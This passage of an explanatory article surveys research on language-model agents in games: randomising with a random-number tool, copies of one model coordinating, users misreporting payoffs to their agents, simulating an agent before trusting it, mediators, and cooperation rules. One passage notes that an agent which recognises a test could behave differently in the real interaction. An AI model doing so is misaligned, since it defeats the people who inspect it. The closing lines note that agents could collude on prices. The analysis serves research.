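- **A record of earlier choices.** Foster showed models their previous choices in runs of ten decisions. With equal probabilities, five of the six models then chose each action about half the time, but they did so by switching after 80% to 99% of decisions. All 48 of Gemma's runs contained exactly five of each action, whereas fair coin tosses would do that in about 12 runs.

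The models' totals in these runs look like those of a good randomiser, but an opponent who saw the sequence of moves could win most rounds.

### Random numbers from outside

Foster also gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. To choose an action with probability 1/4, for example, a model could request a number and choose that action if the number was below 0.25. When the probabilities were stated, all six models used the tool in at least 99% of decisions and chose the less likely action in 17% to 19% of replies, close to the correct 17%.

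In the game, the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool and with what probabilities. The first three columns of results are for Row at k = 8, where Row plays Top 50% of the time in equilibrium. The last two columns show the opponent's average gain across all versions of the game.

| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Decisions using the tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
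|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 98% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 80% | 24% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 92% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 74% | 55% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 38% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99% | 1% | 24% | 11% |

Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action. As Row at k = 8, it had already rated Top as the better action and hardly ever used the tool. Gemma could act on probabilities, but it failed to identify the need for them as Row at k = 8.

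Nemotron used the tool in most of its decisions as Column too, but with the wrong probabilities, an error that better random numbers can't correct. It chose Left 31% of the time at k = 8 instead of 12.5%. A Row player who always chose Top would earn about 3.1u against that mixture, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium.

The gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but that doesn't prove these models were safe. Foster had only ten replies to each prompt, so he couldn't rule out that an opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities for every prompt would gain up to 14% against Haiku and 19% against Luna.

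Telling a model that it should randomise may help, at least if the model is capable enough. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had models play a game in which each side has seven horses of different speeds. In every round, both players pick a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster one scores a point. If a player picks at random, each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to meet any of the player's, so the opponent scores 3.5 points on average whatever order they choose. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to pick at random.

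Before each choice, Yang offered the model a horse that a computer had drawn at random, so the model only had to decide whether to accept it. When the prompt explained that random choice was the equilibrium, the stronger of the five models mostly accepted the random horse when they played each other. The weaker ones kept to fixed habits, such as using their fastest horse early, and the stronger models often stopped randomising to exploit those habits. This was sensible because an equilibrium strategy only protects a player from losing and doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. The comparison between models is rough because each pair played only ten tournaments and all five models date from early 2025.

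Foster suggests that users who know the right probabilities should state them and supply the tool, and that other users should check a model's choice frequencies before relying on it. He tested stated probabilities with the tool only in the task without an opponent. The checks are only a proposal. They would have to be done separately for each version of a prompt, since the k = 2 results show that totals across versions can be misleading.

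### Copies that choose alike

Predictability can also do harm when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose the two users who each choose one of two identical machines are copies of one model. If both pick the first-listed machine, they collide every time, instead of half the time as they would if each chose at random, and the cost is twice the optimum. That exceeds the price of anarchy of 3/2, which applies only to equilibria. This outcome isn't an equilibrium because either copy would gain by switching.

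Foster's data suggest that this could easily happen. He compared separate replies to the same prompt, treating them as the choices of two copies of one model. When the copies played as Row at k = 2 with reasoning, they chose the same action 94% to 100% of the time. With the random number tool, they did so 49% to 52% of the time, about as often as two independent coin tosses would match. He did not have copies play an anti-coordination game against each other, so they could behave differently there, especially if they knew they were facing a copy.

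Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, did tell models this. They tested 13 models in single-round games without communication, and asked each copy to state its probabilities instead of picking an action. They calculated the expected result from those probabilities, so the score didn't depend on whether a model could act on them. A score of 1 is the best possible joint result, 0 matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible joint result.

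Anti-coordination was the hardest type of game for the eleven open-weight models, which are small by current standards. Several scored below −0.5. If two copies earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 otherwise, a score of −0.5 means they choose the same action three-quarters of the time, as they would if both put 85% on one action. These models could have scored 0 by stating 50/50. They failed because they chose the wrong probabilities, so a random number generator alone wouldn't have helped. The same tendency to choose the same action helped in games where the copies needed to match. In stag hunt and public goods games, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

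The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Two copies that receive identical prompts and choose independently must use the same probabilities, so with two actions they can't choose differently more than half the time, which is also the limit for robots that share one trained policy. Something must therefore have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the copies had no player index, but their description of the method refers to them as "Players 1 and 2". If the prompts included those numbers, the better models may have used them to decide who took which action, in which case their scores would show skill at using a label rather than at mixing.

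Larger groups did worse. With four to six copies in two teams, most open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in most games once each copy had three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues left out the commercial models because of the cost.

Giving two copies of a model different labels doesn't always help them coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ten steps to collect eight targets. In each step, both copies picked a target at the same moment, and if they picked the same one, neither got it. At temperature zero, the copies never finished, even when one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels didn't determine which copy should take which target, so after each collision both copies revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

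At a normal temperature, copies with these labels and a standard reasoning prompt finished 41% of the time. Asking each copy to predict the other raised this to 73%. Yuan and colleagues then prompted the copies to work out from the scene whether to divide the targets, and to use their labels to decide who took which part. With this prompt, the copies finished 99% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents who choose independently with the same probabilities from K targets must collide with probability at least 1/K. Even with the best such probabilities, the chance of collecting all eight targets without a collision is

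7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

However, the copies can collide six times and still finish within the ten-step limit. If both picked at random among the remaining targets, they would finish in time in about 98% of runs. Real random numbers should therefore do almost as well as the special prompt on this task, though with more collisions. Yuan and colleagues raised the temperature but did not test an outside source of random numbers. Random numbers would not help in another of their tasks, where both copies had to pick the same target, but the special prompt succeeded every time.

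Copies may also recognise that they need to behave differently and still fail to do so. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.5 plays a game with five levers. Two players must pull the same lever, but each sees the levers numbered in a different order. Claude noted that if both players moved to the other's lever, they would just swap places. It proposed that each player start at their own lever 1 and then move only if the other's lever has a higher number. But if they start at different levers, each sees the other's lever as numbered higher than 1, so both move and they swap places anyway.

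This rule doesn't work. Unless both players happen to start at the same lever, each sees the other at a lever numbered above 1, so both move and swap places. Each then sees the other at lever 1, so both stay where they are from then on. The model's argument assumed that if one player sees a higher number, the other sees a lower one, which is true only if they number the levers in the same way.

If the copies can exchange a single message, they can use random numbers to do better than the mixed equilibrium. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each player generates and shares a string of random bits, and the players use the order of the strings to assign roles. With ten bits each, two players get the same string less than 0.1% of the time, and otherwise they can always choose different actions. Given how models behave when asked to toss a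 coin, the bits should come from outside the model, because two copies that made up their own might well send each other the same string.

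## Designing rules for groups of AI agents

Classical mechanism design assumes that players have fixed preferences, choose independently and reach an equilibrium. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. Users choose their agents' goals, several agents may run on the same model, and language models often fail to play a mixed equilibrium even when they can calculate it. But people can inspect and test an agent before it acts, which gives designers options they don't have with human players.

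### Users who mislead their own agents

Many advertisers enter a few figures on a platform and let a learning agent bid for them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether such users should give their agents their true payoffs. One of their examples is a lopsided version of Matching Pennies that two agents play repeatedly. The payoffs below follow from the equilibria they report.

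| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

The row user privately knows the 2 and reports some number c in its place. The column user privately knows the 3 and reports d. The agents then play the reported game, which has a single, mixed equilibrium. If both agents are no-regret learners, their average play approaches it, although their strategies may keep cycling. By the indifference conditions,

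probability of Top = (d + 1)/(d + 3), probability of Left = 2/(c + 3).

With honest reports, the row agent plays Top 2/3 of the time and the column agent plays Left 2/5 of the time. The row user earns 1/5 and the column user 1/3.

The row user's report changes only the column agent's mixture. If the row user reports a value of 1 instead of 2 for Top against Left, the row agent has less reason to play Top, so the column agent must play Left more often to keep the row agent indifferent. The probability of Left rises from 2/5 to 1/2. Since the row user still values Top against Left at 2, their true earnings rise from 1/5 to 1/3.

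The column user can do the same, so the users are playing a game of their own, in which each user's report sets the other agent's mixture. If the probability of Top is p, a small increase in the probability of Left changes the row user's true earnings at the rate 5p − 2, so the row user has no reason to change the report when p is 2/5. The column user has no reason to change theirs when the probability of Left is 1/3. The reports that produce these probabilities are c = 3 and d = 1/3, so both users misreport in equilibrium.

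Their earnings are 1/5 and 1/3, the same as with honest reports, but the outcomes occur with different frequencies. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that earnings are the same as with honest reports in every two-action game in which the players want opposite things and the only equilibrium is fully mixed.

| Outcome | Honest reports | Users' equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 27% | 13% |
| Top, Right | 40% | 27% |
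| Bottom, Left | 13% | 20% |
| Bottom, Right | 20% | 40% |

A designer who knew the users' true payoffs would predict their earnings correctly but would expect Bottom against Right to occur half as often as it does. This error would matter if that outcome harmed someone else. In this class of games, honesty is an equilibrium only if both agents play their first action equally often, as in ordinary Matching Pennies.

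In other games, misreporting changes the earnings too. Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 1/2 and sell at a price of 1 minus their total output. With honest reports, each agent produces 1/6, the price is 2/3 and each firm earns 1/36. A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce more, which leads the rival's agent to produce less. When both firms do this, they report a cost of 2/5 and produce 1/5 each. The price falls to 3/5, which benefits buyers, and each firm's profit falls to 1/50. In another of the paper's examples, misreporting benefits both users. One has a dominant action and earns 2 under honest reports, but if both misreport, they can get close to 3 and 4.

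Kolumbus and Nisan describe a companion paper in which the effect undermines a standard auction design. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. But when learning agents do the bidding, users gain by misstating their values to their agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than their value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

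Equilibrium play is a better assumption for AI agents than for people, at least for average play in games like these, because the agents' algorithms have a proven guarantee. The assumption of fixed preferences fails, though, because users choose strategically which payoffs their agents pursue. These results describe the long run, and a user needs to understand the other side's agent well to find a profitable lie.

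### Inspecting an agent before trusting it

The owner of an AI agent can let the other side test whether the agent will keep a promise, while a person can't easily prove that they will keep one. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies when such testing helps both sides. In its main example, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot, which will either share the profit or steal the loan. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

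| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that partial trust isn't available. Bob never does worse with a robot that defects, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot and learn what it will do. If she always did so, Bob would always send a cooperative robot. But then she could save the 2 by trusting it blindly, which would tempt Bob to cheat. In equilibrium, Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts blindly. She earns 17.6 and Bob earns 20. As in the inspection game, the rate of cheating depends on the inspector's payoffs. Here it equals the 2 she pays to simulate divided by the loss of 100 that simulating a defecting robot prevents.

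This cooperation collapses if the robot uses a random number generator that Alice can't predict, because a simulation then reveals only the robot's probabilities. After simulating, Alice will trust any robot that cooperates at least 5/6 of the time, since trusting it earns her at least zero on average. Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that, so simulating leaves Alice 2 worse off than walking out. She therefore stops simulating and walks out.

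Partial trust restores the benefit, as long as the robot can't tell whether Alice trusts it fully or partially. For example, she might give partial trust by quietly keeping her money where it is harder to steal. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice now responds to the simulation with partial instead of full trust, which costs Bob money. A robot at that threshold earns Alice 5.9, more than the simulation costs. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends such a robot 92% of the time and sends one that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without checking. She earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

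Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the probabilities also helps in some games that require both trust and coordination. Learning them can't help both sides if the robot sees Alice's choice before acting and never picks a reply when another would be better for both. Sometimes learning only the probabilities is better than learning the exact action. For example, if Bob must protect his profits with a random password, a simulation that revealed the password would let Alice steal the profits, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. In general, deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard.

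Allowing this kind of simulation doesn't remove the old equilibria. If Bob sends the same untrustworthy robot every time, Alice gains nothing by checking it, so walking out remains an equilibrium.

In these games the players no longer choose independently, because Alice can base her action on Bob's actual strategy. Commitments are more credible than they are among people, because a robot carries out the strategy Bob gave it. But this holds only if the robot behaves in the real interaction as it did in the simulation, and an agent that recognises a test could behave differently. The random number tool that made Foster's models less predictable and harder to exploit would also hide their exact actions from a partner who wants to check them.

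### When competitors use the same model

Two producers who ask the same AI tool for ideas may get the same idea and have to share the market for it. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models the users of such tools as players in a game. Each answer has a value, and a user earns less from it if others offer the same one. Users can make a tool's answers more or less varied, but they can't change which answer it ranks as more likely, so they can't choose their strategies as freely as players in most games can.

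For example, suppose two users share a tool whose first-ranked answer is worth 1 and whose second is worth 0.8. If both give the same answer, they split its value. This is an anti-coordination game with a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 0.4, so in the symmetric equilibrium each user gives the first answer with probability 2/3. Their combined earnings would be highest if that probability were 5/9.

| Number of users | First answer, symmetric equilibrium | First answer, highest combined earnings |
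|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 3 | 60% | 53% |

Raghavan proves for the general model that stronger competition makes answers more diverse, but still less diverse than would be best for the group. In the example, a user who gives the same answer as a rival takes half the answer's value from the rival and adds nothing to the total. Since users don't count the rival's loss, they choose the more valuable answer too often. Together the two users earn 1.33, slightly less than the best possible 1.36.

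Switching tools can help a user more than adjusting the settings. If one user always gives the first answer, a rival with the same tool can earn at most 0.65, by giving each answer half the time. A rival whose tool ranks the answers in the opposite order can always give the second answer and earn 0.8. With no competitors, a user would earn 0.9 with that other tool and 1 with the first, so a test that scores models one at a time would favor the first tool, which is the wrong choice for this rival.

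Raghavan tested the idea with language models playing Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. Changing the prompt did little to vary a model's answers, but different models gave substantially different ones. Which model did best depended on how many others were competing.

The game is symmetric because all users want the same thing from the tool. This assumption is more plausible for people typing similar requests into one product than for people deciding by themselves. The conclusions apply only where similarity harms users. If users gained by matching, as with a shared file format, relying on one model could help them.

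### The choice of agent as a game

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of which agents to deploy, made before any of them interact, as a game. They argue that a mediator, such as the platform that hosts the agents, should influence this choice.

In one example, two companies each choose whether their negotiating agents will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. The first company prefers ordinary language and the second prefers the structured format, but both do badly if their choices differ.

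| | Language | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 8. In the mixed equilibrium, each company chooses its own favourite format with probability 7/12. The companies then choose different formats 51% of the time, and the expected total payoff drops to 11/6.

The mediator can remove the mixed equilibrium by promising to pay 8 to a company that chooses ordinary language when the other does not. Ordinary language is then better for each company whatever the other does. If the other company chooses ordinary language, the first company gets 5 instead of −2 by choosing it too, and the second gets 3 instead of −2. If the other company does not, the first gets 6 instead of 3 by choosing ordinary language, and the second gets 6 instead of 5. Both companies therefore choose it, and the mediator never has to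 pay.

This relies on a general result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, and it is much simpler than the mechanisms economists use to find out players' preferences, because here the mediator already knows the payoffs. It costs nothing only if nobody makes a mistake. If each company independently chose the wrong format 5% of the time, the mediator would pay out an average of 0.76 per negotiation.

A mediator can also ban some options. In another example, two companies choose between strong and cheap models, and the second can add a tool that shows market prices. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models and the second adds the tool, giving each company a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better if they used strong models without the tool. Banning the tool raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but it doesn't lead both companies to use strong models, and the second company's payoff falls slightly,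 to 3.85.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then apply the idea to existing benchmark data on language models bargaining with each other. Two people each choose one of 13 models, and the payoffs are the average results of each pairing. The only equilibrium they report pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a platform allowed only Gemini models, except the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash, the combined payoff would be 11% higher. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well would create a second equilibrium, which the platform would miss if it checked only the better one. In this second equilibrium, both people choose Gemini 1.5 Flash and do worse than with no restriction at all.

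Recommending pairings and giving agents vouchers for following them would raise the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

These are calculations from measured payoffs, not trials in which people chose models under each rule. The models are also old, and the payoffs are small averages, so measurement error could change the predicted equilibrium. Still, designing for agents has an advantage over designing for people, because a platform can measure the payoffs by running every pair of agents against each other before it sets the rules. But it can't assume that the set of agents will stay the same, because its rules affect which ones people deploy.

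### Can reasoning agents reach equilibrium unaided?

If capable agents reached an equilibrium without help, designers could at least rely on the theory's assumption that agents play one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that certain agents, without special training, eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium when they play the same game indefinitely.

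Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies its opponent might be using and updates the probability of each after every round. It then draws one strategy from the list according to those probabilities and plays a best reply to it. Kang considers this more realistic for language models than always maximising expected payoff, because their output is partly random.

The random pick does little harm once the agent is fairly sure about its opponent. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two such picks would differ. An agent that thinks its opponent has a 90% chance of using one strategy and a 10% chance of using another loses at most 0.18 on average. At 99% and 1%, it loses at most 0.02. If the agents learn to predict each other's play, their best replies to these predictions become nearly best replies to each other's actual strategies, so their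 play comes close to an equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't apply to games such as rock-paper-scissors, because one of its assumptions excludes games without a pure equilibrium. It therefore doesn't conflict with the proof by Flokas and colleagues that mixed equilibria are unstable for a broad family of learning algorithms. The theorem also assumes that the agent's list includes the opponent's true strategy, and that the evidence eventually rules out any alternative that would call for a different reply.

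The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation under threat of retaliation can be one too. Kang shows that agents that predict only the next move and respond to it end up in an equilibrium of the single round, which here means defection. Agents have to plan ahead to sustain cooperation.

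Kang reports that simulations of five games, using copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, support these predictions. In the planning version, the model chose the opponent's likely strategy from a fixed menu, and a procedure then compared possible replies by simulating future rounds. The model needed this added structure but no extra training. The proof's condition about ruling out alternatives has been checked only for a smaller menu than the one the simulations may use. Equilibrium play may therefore be a reasonable assumption for agents built this way, but these results don't justify assuming it for every capable model.

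### Testing rules that support cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how six language models behave under different rules. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game, in which everyone benefits from a contribution but the contributor gets back less than they put in. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

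With no additional rules, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and did worst. Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of rules:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see their new partner's record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
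- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments between them that depend on their actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Osborne's payoffs (3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates. A contract that makes each defector pay the other player 2 has an even stronger effect, because cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does.

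The models had to propose such mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four, so none achieves full implementation.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection using replicator dynamics, in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

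| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The theory didn't predict these differences. Each combination of models ran only three times, and the reported margins of error are too wide to tell whether contracts or mediation ranked higher, or which of the two kinds of reputation did. But the gap between having no rules and having contracts is far too large to be due to chance.

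Reputation did not work as intended. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. In a Prisoner's Dilemma test, models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although this should weaken the incentive to protect a reputation.

The weaker models had other problems. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator the players had chosen. In a separate stag hunt, contracts were the only rules that failed to solve the coordination problem for these two models, perhaps because the extra steps confused them.

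Such models become rare after selection, which is partly why cooperation rises. Selection could favour only the six models tested, none of which was built to exploit the others. The result therefore doesn't show that cooperation would survive the introduction of an agent built to do so, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

A designer could predict the models' preferences more easily than people's. In Goeree and Holt's bargaining experiment, people gave up money rather than accept an unfair offer. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points and rarely about inequality, although it may not show what determined their choices. A designer could rely less on the models to play an equilibrium, because the same models did well under some rules and badly under others that could, in theory, have supported the same outcome.

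Designers also don't always want agents to cooperate. In the study's version of the traveler's dilemma, players set prices and cooperate by keeping them high. If the agents were competing shops, a contract that achieved this would count as a success in the table, but a competition regulator would call it collusion.
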